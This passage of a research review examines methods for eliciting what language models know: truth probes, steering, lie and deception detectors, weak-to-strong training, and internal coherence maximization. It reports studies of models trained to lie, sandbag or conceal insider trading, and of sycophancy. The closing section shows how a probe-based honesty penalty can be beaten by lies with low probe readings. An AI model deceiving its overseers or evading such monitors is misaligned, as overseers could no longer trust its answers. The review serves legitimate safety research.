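| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

All three probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so classification accuracy was a poor guide to how well a direction would steer the model. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) found the same in *Representation Engineering* for a different concept, how desirable a situation is. Logistic regression gave the most accurate probe, but strengthening or suppressing its direction hardly changed what the model wrote.

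Li, Patel and colleagues (*Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023) steered models towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They fitted one probe to each attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the best head's probe distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy. At every token the model wrote, they then shifted the outputs of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, each by 15 standard deviations along its own truth direction. The difference-of-means direction again steered better than the direction given by the probe's weights, and the CCS direction did little better than a random one.

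Their best-known result is for Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, whose score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise get full marks by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Stronger steering produced more such replies. Directions found on TruthfulQA also improved LLaMA's results on three general question sets, but by much less. It gained 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 4.5 on MMLU.

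The shift is the same for every input, so it adds almost no computation, and a developer can write it permanently into the model's bias terms. Li and colleagues released a Llama 2 chat model edited in this way. The edit involves no training step, so it narrowly falls outside the definition of a production training method.

Zou and colleagues mostly found their directions without truth labels. They ran the same text with an instruction to be truthful and an instruction to be untruthful, and used the difference in activations. Computing this difference separately for each input and adding it to the activations raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA from 35.9% to 54.0%, but took more than three times the computation. Another version, which needed less computation, fine-tuned a small set of added weights to make the model's activations match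 the steered ones, and reached 47.5%. This version trains the model on an honesty direction. The target activations come from a frozen copy of the model, so the model can't improve its score by changing them.

The standard test picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as text, which isn't the same as asking the model for its opinion. Zou and colleagues therefore read too much into the low starting score when they attribute it largely to dishonesty. When they asked the same model to rate in words how truthful each answer was, it scored 50.3%, so changing the question produced most of the improvement that steering did.

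### Models that err for Bob

The experiment closest to the 2021 problem used the quirky models from the previous section. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, which made 96 models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice", but followed a plausible but wrong rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so a quirky model should accept 25 + 18 = 53 for Bob and reject it for Alice. Other rules were that a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive, and that one sentence contradicts another if it contains a word such as "not".

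The researchers fitted probes only in Alice's contexts and tested them in Bob's. In Alice's contexts, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. The labels are consistent with both, just as they were with both the direct translator and the human simulator.

How well the probes transferred depended on the layer. Probes on the middle layers transferred well, but some on later layers switched to the model's wrong answer in Bob's contexts. A developer without labels for Bob's contexts couldn't test which layer worked best there. Mallen and colleagues therefore used only Alice's data to choose the layer, taking the earliest one whose AUROC, measured from the chance level of 0.5, was at least 95% of the best layer's.

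They reported the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which uses the activations for both possible answers. When trained in Alice's contexts and tested in Bob's, it recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

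In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, which closed 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87 (calculated from unrounded numbers). Results varied widely between question sets.

| Question set | Share of the gap recovered, easy Alice to hard Bob |
|---|---|
| Hemisphere of a city | 92% |
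| Sentiment of a review | 92% |
| Multiplication | 88% |
| Addition | 81% |
| Subtraction | 49% |
| Science questions | 40% |

Two other sets, on capital cities and authors, gave meaningless values below −100%, because the models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes, which left the gap close to zero. These values did not distort the average, since the researchers averaged the AUROCs before calculating the share.

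CCS recovered 54% when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted to all the questions, including Bob's. Its advantage was supposed to be that people could fit it to the questions they wanted answered, but doing so made it much worse in this test.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of the anomaly detection that the Alignment Research Center had proposed in 2022. They collected the probes' outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for a new question lay from these, relative to their usual spread. The best detectors, fitted without any of Bob's questions, separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.95.

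The scores of these detectors were lower on the sets where the models answered Alice and Bob much alike, which suggests that the detectors responded at least partly to the wrong answering and not only to the different name in the prompt. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a real detector would need one that does not flag honest answers merely because the questions are hard.

These are the best results probes have achieved on a test designed for ELK, but the test was easy. A short fine-tuning run taught each model one simple rule, triggered by one name. Most of the runs trained only a small number of added weights. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, the best probe's share fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. Production post-training lasts much longer and changes far more than one behaviour.

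### Whether a truth probe reads belief

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann objected that probes like these may track something other than what a model believes. According to Marks and Tegmark, Levinstein and Herrmann had found that an earlier truth probe, by Azaria and Mitchell, failed on statements containing the word "not". Such a probe has probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in its training data.

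Negated statements deal with that particular feature. But Marks and Tegmark concede that their data can't distinguish truth from common belief or verifiability, because all their true statements are also commonly believed and verifiable. A probe for what people commonly believe would be a kind of human simulator, so it wouldn't solve the vault problem.

A probe trained on labelled statements might track something other than truth, such as common belief. Researchers can rule out most of these alternatives by adding statements on which the alternative and the truth disagree, such as well-known misconceptions. They can't rule out the 2021 report's simulator of the best-informed labellers this way, because it is wrong only where nobody can supply a correct label.

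Steering experiments don't settle whether a probe has found truth or probability either. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Marks and Tegmark found a direction by comparing likely and unlikely text that had no factual content. Adding this direction to the model's activations scored 0.70 at making the model call false Spanish translations true, compared with 0.85 for the best truth direction. They couldn't explain why it worked so well, though truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated in the Spanish translation statements.

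A toy model gives one reason why truth directions exist. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements occur near other true ones and false statements near other false ones. The network first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line, because this helped it predict the text that followed. They found a matching pattern in pretrained language models. If this is how the direction arises, it may be closer to a representation of whether the surrounding text is generally accurate than to a belief the model holds regardless of context.

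A model playing a conspiracy theorist can write claims that contradict the facts, so role-play can test whether a probe tracks the truth or what the character would say. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes from earlier work on 8,916 human-reviewed answers from three models playing such characters. Many failed, especially at telling correct from incorrect answers given under the same character prompt. A probe can look accurate when the lies and the truths come from different prompts, because it can then separate them by recognizing the prompt alone.

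### Deception probes and newer lie detectors

To train probes for monitoring, researchers increasingly label what a model does rather than whether a statement is true, so they have to define a lie carefully. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. It also scores each probe on types of lies that were absent from the probe's training data.

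In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained several deception probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. It tested them on situations unlike the training data, in which the model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression did best at separating deceptive replies from transcripts unrelated to deception, and about as well at separating them from honest replies. The second comparison is more informative because honest and deceptive replies to the same situation share their subject matter.

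Testing such probes properly requires a model that demonstrably believes the opposite of what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained thirteen such models, all of which reason in writing before they answer, and used that reasoning to verify their hidden beliefs. He compared four detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a language model that reads the written reasoning. Across 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters, all four were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. On the thirteen trained models, both probes and the classifier did much worse. Only the language model still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and Cooney cautions that this is partly because he chose beliefs that show up in written reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence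 claims about what a model believes.

This result is stronger evidence against the probes than the quirky-model results are for them. Both tests used models trained to say false things, but Cooney's covered larger and more recent models that reason before answering. Some of the drop may still come from the trained models themselves, if their training produced beliefs that are visible in writing but unusual in their activations.

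Researchers have also tried to find deception without fitting a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that separates activations into many features, which another model can label automatically. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), using features labelled as deception-related did not stop models from lying strategically, although features showed some clear patterns in an insider-trading scenario. Either the labels were wrong, or strategic deception doesn't correspond to single features.

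It is sometimes possible to elicit a model's hidden knowledge without access to its internals. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without ever saying it. Methods that used only the model's text recovered the word, as did methods that read its activations.

The highest recent accuracy figures for eliciting latent knowledge deserve little trust. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) combines sparse autoencoders, causal tests and steering, and reports an average accuracy of 84.7%, which it puts 6.2% above CCS and 9.1% above direct probing. But the six results in its table average 83.4%, and the leads over CCS and direct probing come to 9.4 and 15.0 points. It also misattributes CCS and the ELK problem to the quirky-models paper. More seriously, the procedure as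 described starts from the correct answer. It selects features that differ between the correct answer and the wrong ones, keeps those that make the correct answer more probable, and steers along them. The first step could not run on a question whose answer nobody knows.

Other successors give more than a yes-or-no answer. Some train a second network to describe the model's activations in words, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a persona inside the model itself to report what the model has withheld.

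### Why not fine-tune on the labels?

One objection to truth probes, described in the first section, is that a developer with labels good enough to fit a probe could fine-tune the model on them instead. Fine-tuning can adjust every layer, so in principle it can use any information that a linear probe reads from a single layer, which would make the probe redundant.

One defence of probes is that they need fewer labels. Li and colleagues tested this by giving each method the same 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, about 40 questions with roughly 300 labelled answers, and applying it to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Few-shot prompting, the simplest method, puts example questions and answers into the prompt.

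| Method | True and informative | True |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% |
| Steering | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Few-shot prompting and steering | 51.4% | 53.5% |

Steering beat fine-tuning mostly because the fine-tuned model gave more uninformative answers; the share of true answers differed by only two points. Prompting made better use of the same labels than either method and needed no access to activations. Adding steering to prompting raised the main score by about two points. The models were also weak by today's standards, and none of the methods compared was the full post-training that a released assistant goes through.

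Needing a few hundred fewer labels matters little to a developer who already collects them in bulk. For questions that people can't check, a probe has no more labels to train on than fine-tuning does.

The other reply is that probes may transfer better than fine-tuning, and the quirky models show how that could happen. Suppose a developer has labels only for Alice's questions. The quirky model already answers those correctly, so fine-tuning on them has almost nothing to correct, and the model would probably still give Bob wrong answers. A probe fitted to the same labels recovered most of the right answers for Bob. Mallen and colleagues compared seven kinds of probe with one another and with random probes, but not with a fine-tuned model, so this advantage is plausible but has not been measured.

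The probe's usefulness also depends on the developer not knowing about Bob. A developer who did know could label some easy questions in Bob's contexts and fine-tune the model on them, which would make the probe redundant again. The probe adds something only if the model misreports in situations that its developer can't find or recreate. Cooney's trained models come closest to testing that case, and the probes lost much of their accuracy on them.

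The redundancy argument mostly supports low demand as the reason this work produced no production training method. Labelled probes let developers score any statement with little compute, and by 2023 researchers had published average results for these scores on real models. On the questions where those results were good, prompting or fine-tuning did about as well. The worst-case standard had little influence, since none of these teams required a guarantee. The objective is still missing for questions people cannot already judge, because labels cannot define the score there.

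The argument is weakest against probes that aren't used to train the model. Once a model has been fine-tuned on a set of labels, those labels can't serve as an independent check on it, whereas a probe reads the model without changing it. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers or human judgement, provided it makes different mistakes. This favours using probes as monitors. Rewarding the model for a good probe reading removes some of that independence, because training then pushes the model towards the probe's mistakes.

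## Fine-tuning a model without trusted labels

A probe doesn't change a model's answers. To change them, developers have to train the model, but nobody has trusted labels for questions that people can't judge. Researchers have therefore tried training on labels they know are partly wrong, labels the model generated itself, and correct labels for easier questions.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

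OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves. No such models existed, so the team replaced the people with a small model, which supervised a more capable one using labels that were partly wrong. Collin Burns had also led the work on contrast-consistent search (CCS), and the paper described the new set-up as a general way to study problems like ELK by experiment.

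They first fine-tuned the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels. It then labelled new examples, getting some wrong, and they fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those flawed labels. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the large model on correct labels to measure how well the student could have done. As with the probes on quirky models, the main measure was the share of a gap recovered, in this case the performance gap between the supervisor and the second copy.

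If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would be the counterpart of a human simulator and would recover none of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was close to them in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. On the last task, which used the comparisons OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

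Burns and colleagues suggest that students can outperform their supervisors because pretraining has already taught them most of the task, and because a smaller model's mistakes are hard to imitate. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes, even though training rewarded copying. But on the reward-model data, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy rose and then fell during training, before it had seen every example once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper from 2025, also warns against training the student for too long. It traces the method's main limits to the supervisor's quality and the training objective.

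To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions. If the student gives "true" a probability of 0.9 but the supervisor's label is "false", the ordinary loss pushes the student towards "false" and the added term pushes it back towards "true". The term raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

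No fix worked on every task. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped on chess, hardly helped on the language tasks and did not help with reward modelling. Results were weakest on reward modelling, the task closest to production post-training. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept, not "practical solutions we recommend deploying today".

The language results may also overstate how well the method works. A pretrained model has learned a great deal about how people think, so it may copy human mistakes much more easily than a small model's mistakes. People can also do the tasks that were tested, and the pretraining text contained many examples of them doing so. For the largest models, prompting with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well on many tasks as fine-tuning on correct labels, so the knowledge needed for those tasks wasn't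 hard to elicit.

### An objective for generated labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, removed the supervisor altogether in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that is coherent according to the pretrained model, then fine-tunes the model on them. Burns co-authored this paper too.

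The search tries to maximize a score for the whole labelled set D:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the labels predict one another. The model assigns a probability to each example's label, given all the other labeled examples. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is never positive, and higher is better. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled "true". α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D) and usually starts at 50.

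Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

They give no numbers, so the probabilities below are invented. For simplicity, all four labels in a row have the same probability.

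| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the top row follow the ordinary idea of harmlessness, so a model can predict the fourth from the other three. Reversing every label would be just as consistent, but the model learned what "true" means in pretraining and assigns the reversed labels a lower probability. ICM therefore doesn't need anyone to decide which group is the true one, whereas CCS does. The labels in the third row mark both honesty and cheating on tests as acceptable, and no familiar idea connects the two.

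The bottom row has the highest score, although it is useless. A language model that sees the same label repeatedly gives that label a high probability of coming next, so identical labels predict one another very well. The formula counts each of the two contradictory pairs once in each direction, and the resulting penalty of 4 is too small to matter when α is 50. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U(D) alone left many contradictions in practice, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

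### How the search works

Trying every possible labelling of a few thousand examples would take far too long. The search starts with about eight examples and gives them random labels. It then picks another example, preferably one logically connected to those already in the set, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability.

If the new label causes a contradiction, the search tries each consistent pair of labels for the two conflicting examples and keeps the pair with the highest score. Suppose the set already labels "5 + 5 = 8" as true, and the new example is "5 + 5 = 10". The search can label the new statement false, or label it true and change the old one to false. It makes this repair before accepting or rejecting the new label, so an early mistake doesn't block a correct label.

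The search uses simulated annealing. It always accepts a change that raises the score, U(D), and accepts one that lowers the score by d with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on. With the published settings, a fall of 2 has an 82% chance of acceptance at the first step and 21% at the thousandth. This lets the search move away from a bad start and then settle. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

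The predictability term partly addresses the arbitrary-feature theorem about CCS. Labels that depend on whether a question has an even number of letters can be perfectly consistent, but a pretrained model would predict them poorly from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) expresses this in terms of description length, where the most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description under the pretrained model.

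But the shortest description isn't necessarily true. As with CCS, labels that follow common belief may be just as coherent as true labels.

### Results and attempts to reproduce them

These are the accuracies of Llama 3 models given labels from different sources. The reference labels are the benchmark's correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they are one person's judgement of which of two assistant replies is better.

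| Benchmark | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Gender of a blog's author | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The blog task is the most relevant to ELK because the model is much better at it than people are. Five annotators looked at pairs of posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and correctly identified the man's post about 60% of the time. Training on their labels would have taught the model to do worse than it could, while ICM worked nearly as well as training on correct labels.

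Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one containing the word "sun", but didn't tell the model. ICM did no better than chance, because it can bring out only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

Much simpler methods get most of the same gain. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with random labels into the prompt. This alone recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. The examples showed the model what the task was, even though their labels gave it no information about which answers were right. Bootstrapping, which reuses the model's predictions as the labels for the next prompt, recovered 83% to 100% of the gap when contradictions were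 removed after each round.

Label-free training became less competitive with more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by roughly 10 points. Their label-free methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to near chance. They think large training runs teach a model something new, while label-free methods can only bring out what is already in the model. They didn't test ICM on the larger training set.

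The researchers had trouble running ICM at all. When they used the published code and settings confirmed by ICM's developers, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Users of an unsupervised method couldn't tell when to stop the search, because they would need correct labels to know when accuracy had peaked. The search was also slow, taking hours on four high-end processors for 256 examples, because each step rechecks every label in the set.

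A separate problem with the TruthfulQA score is that, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, ICM's consistency check used the benchmark's answer key. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if both were right or both were wrong. One question is about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If the model correctly labels London as wrong, the check gives Rome and Moscow the correct label too, without the model having to evaluate them. So neither the 90.9% score nor ICM's large lead over CCS on this benchmark is fully label-free.

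### Two experimental Claude assistants

ICM labels whole statements, but an assistant has to write open-ended text. Wen and colleagues therefore used ICM to label which of two replies was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant the same way from human labels. The paper's two versions report different experiments on different Claude models.

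| | Version of June 2025 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Assistant built on | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Pairs of replies | nearly 400,000 | 5,000 |
| Reinforcement learning episodes | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Judge of the assistants | production reward model of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | production reward model of Claude 4 Opus |
| Reward model, compared with the human-labelled one | better (75.0% against 72.2%) | worse on average |
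| Assistant, compared with the human-labelled one | won 60% of comparisons | equal on average |

In the June 2025 version, ICM labelled only 6,000 of the pairs. A first reward model, trained on those pairs, labelled the rest. Using two different Haiku models was an oversight, according to a footnote.

The later version needed a modified search because production conversations can run to thousands of tokens, and a prompt can't hold many of them. This search splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the parts but one, and uses that copy to relabel the part it left out. Within each group of logically connected examples, it keeps the most confident label and changes the others to be consistent with it. It repeats this for each part.

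The assistant trained on these labels scored higher than its counterpart on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, at 2.5 times the speed on chat. With 5,000 pairs, ICM gave a slightly better reward model than human labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but human labels gave a better one on the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Much of the difference came from two difficult test sets, where the reward model trained on human labels reached 66% and most others were near chance. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to work better than human labels once models are far better than people at the task, though these results don't yet show a trend in that direction.

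Of the methods that grew out of work on latent knowledge, ICM came closest to production. It trained the model itself, started from the base model of a commercial product and held up through 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. But the ICM assistant and the human-labelled assistant it was compared with were both experiments. In the 2025 comparison, the ICM assistant beat the human-labelled one only 60% of the time, while the released Claude 3.5 Haiku beat the human-labelled one 92% of the time. Wen and colleagues expected this, since the released model trained for much longer on far more data. Anthropic hasn't publicly documented using ICM to make any released model.

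The method also still relied on human judgement. The researchers used production reward models to judge which assistant was better. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post on Anthropic's research blog, Wen and colleagues say that people still have to describe the task or write the principles, because the method gives them limited control over the result. They propose using ICM to label which reply follows a written principle more closely.

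Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) weakens the explanation that researchers had no objective to optimize, because they had one that could be used in production-style training. They also didn't require a worst-case guarantee. Low demand is a better explanation. Anthropic already had high-quality human labels, and on the strongest model in the study, those labels produced a better reward model than ICM did. A method that only matches human labels on average gives a developer little reason to replace a working pipeline. ICM would be valuable for tasks where human labels are poor, but a developer would then need some reason to trust labels that nobody can check.

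### Where the benchmarks were too easy

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks make such trust seem more justified than it is. In most of them, truth is the most prominent difference between examples, about half the examples are true, and every example has a definite answer. Real tasks may have none of these properties, so Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack them and used these to test existing methods on Llama 3.1 models.

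The methods included CCS, principal component analysis (PCA), bootstrapped prompting and easy-to-hard generalization, which used a probe trained on correct labels for statements about which of two numbers is larger. None of the methods fine-tuned the model. Bootstrapped prompting was used in place of ICM because it produces similar labels with much less compute, so the results apply to ICM only by analogy.

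One dataset paired a right and a wrong solution to each mathematics problem, and competing features reduced accuracy more when they were more prominent. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt added that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 when the tense was changed.

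Naturally occurring distractions were worse. The LIAR dataset labels political statements for both factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, nearly every method's answers agreed more with the leaning labels than with the correctness labels. In a set of online comments, most methods meant to detect sexual explicitness tracked toxicity about as well or better. A developer with only the prompt and the answers would have no sign that the answers were to a different question.

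Because CCS and PCA rely on normalization, they should lose most of the truth signal when nearly all the examples have the same label. On the mathematics problems, both methods got much worse when every training solution was correct, but they did as well as before, or better, when every solution was wrong.

The more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. In practice, developers would have many safe sequences and few or no malicious ones. No method trained on sets that were 99% or 100% safe achieved an AUROC above 0.75 in distinguishing safe sequences from malicious ones. The easy-to-hard probe, trained only on comparisons of numbers, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model.

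That is the best result for easy-to-hard generalization in these tests, because the probe never trains on the unbalanced data and so the imbalance can't affect it. But the result depends on the larger model using a similar direction for "this number is larger" and "this command is safe", and the weaker result on the smaller model shows that developers can't assume a model will do this.

**Questions without a right answer.** The last dataset mixed mathematics solutions with political claims such as what the law should say about bearing arms. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and put the political claims in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this as the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics:

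relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the mathematics scores, P for the political scores, and μ for their averages. If the averages are equal and the variances are 4 for G and 0.25 for P, the result is 2 / 2.125, or 94%. If the method treats both kinds of question alike, the result is 50%. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC over 0.8.

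*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account on Anthropic's blog, explains how this happened. Some methods learned to tell mathematics from politics, and bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. This matters for work such as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, in which Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei apply ICM to moral questions because people find it hard to agree on correct labels. A coherent set of moral labels might express one outlook and still look like a set of facts.

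### Combining methods

Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining methods would do better. An unsupervised method can find the prominent features in the hard data, and labels for easy examples might rule out the irrelevant ones. They trained one probe jointly on the CCS loss for the hard questions and an ordinary loss for the easy ones. They also built ensembles that added up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. Some ensembles gave more weight to the probes that did well on the easy data, while others made each probe agree with the majority.

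The ensembles of principal components were the only methods that tracked factual correctness more than political leaning on LIAR. But they still picked up the toxicity feature in the online comments, and no combination was reliable across the challenges. Clustering the activations before normalizing them, an earlier fix for CCS, made no noticeable difference when the prompt included a professor's opinion.

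Even in these tests, the methods had some help that they wouldn't have in practice. The researchers chose the layer for the probes by how well CCS performed on the unmodified mathematics problems, and they used correct labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". On the other hand, mixing mathematics with politics is artificial, and the researchers didn't test fine-tuning or the weak-to-strong confidence loss, which might have done better.

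Canavan and colleagues worry most about silent failure. Somebody might use an unsupervised method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. They would have no correct labels to test it on, and a good score on school mathematics would be weak evidence that it worked, so they might not discover a problem until it had caused harm.

This evidence partly restores the explanation that the objective is missing. Coherence can serve as a training signal, but what the model learns to report depends on which feature is most prominent in the data. The failures also appeared in average results on ordinary political statements and comments, so they would worry even a developer who doesn't apply the worst-case standard.

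### Telling the model how good the feedback is

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept that the feedback is flawed and describe its flaws to the model. Each training prompt includes a label for the kind of evaluator that gave the feedback. After training, they prompt the model with a label for a better evaluator than any in the training data, hoping the model will work out what that evaluator would want. They present this as a way to use the model's latent knowledge of an ideal evaluator.

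The first experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned on articles with a progressive or conservative slant. The prompts labeled the slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. At test time the label was "UNBIASED", which the model hadn't seen in training. An AI judge compared the model's replies to pairs of requests from opposite political sides.

| Model | Even-handed replies |
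|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without labels | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned with correct labels | 64.8% |
| Not fine-tuned | 82.0% |

The test with shuffled labels shows that the gain came from what the labels meant, not from the extra text. But training on the biased data had lowered the model's score by 32 points, and the labels recovered only 15 of them. A developer with the choice would have done better to skip this training, although the original model refused more requests. Harris and colleagues also caution that the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles and may have favoured its style.

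The second experiment used reinforcement learning on one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether it was correct. The model received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and a reward of s for agreeing with it, where s was a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how suggestible the evaluator was. Agreeing with a wrong answer therefore brought more reward than rejecting it whenever s was above 1. When s is spread evenly over its range, the average reward for agreeing is also 1, so a model without access to s has no incentive to reject wrong answers.

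The model was trained with labels that stated how suggestible the evaluator was, then given a label of 0% after training. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% without labels. In six of nine runs the model learned to follow the labels, but in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as before.

The sums are an easier problem than ELK because the reward depended on whether the user's answer was really correct. Whenever s was below 1, training already rewarded the model for telling the truth, so the label of 0% required it to continue a pattern it had seen. For a question that nobody can check, no evaluator in the training data can reward the truth, however well the label describes that evaluator. A human simulator could also use the labels. If the label described a perfect evaluator, the simulator might predict what a more careful person would believe and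 give that as its answer.

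## Using probe readings as a reward or penalty in training

Label-free fine-tuning takes its training signal from a model's predictions about text. Developers could instead take the signal from the model's activations. If a probe gives deceptive answers a high reading, they can subtract that reading from the reward in reinforcement learning:

R = task reward − λ × probe reading

The number λ sets how much the reading counts. As the first section explained, the reading can fall without the model becoming more honest.

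### Two ways to lower the penalty

Suppose raters prefer a flattering lie to the truth, so the lie earns a task reward of 2 and the honest answer earns 1. The probe readings below are invented.

| Answer | Task reward | Probe reading | R with λ = 2 | R with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lie with a high reading | 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −2.5 |
| Lie with a low reading | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

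The honest answer scores higher than the lie with a high reading, but not higher than the lie with a low one. A lie scores higher than the honest answer if its extra task reward is larger than λ times its extra reading. If the extra task reward is 1, the lie's reading must be less than 0.5 above the honest answer's when λ = 2, and less than 0.2 above it when λ = 5. If the two readings are the same, no value of λ makes the honest answer score higher.

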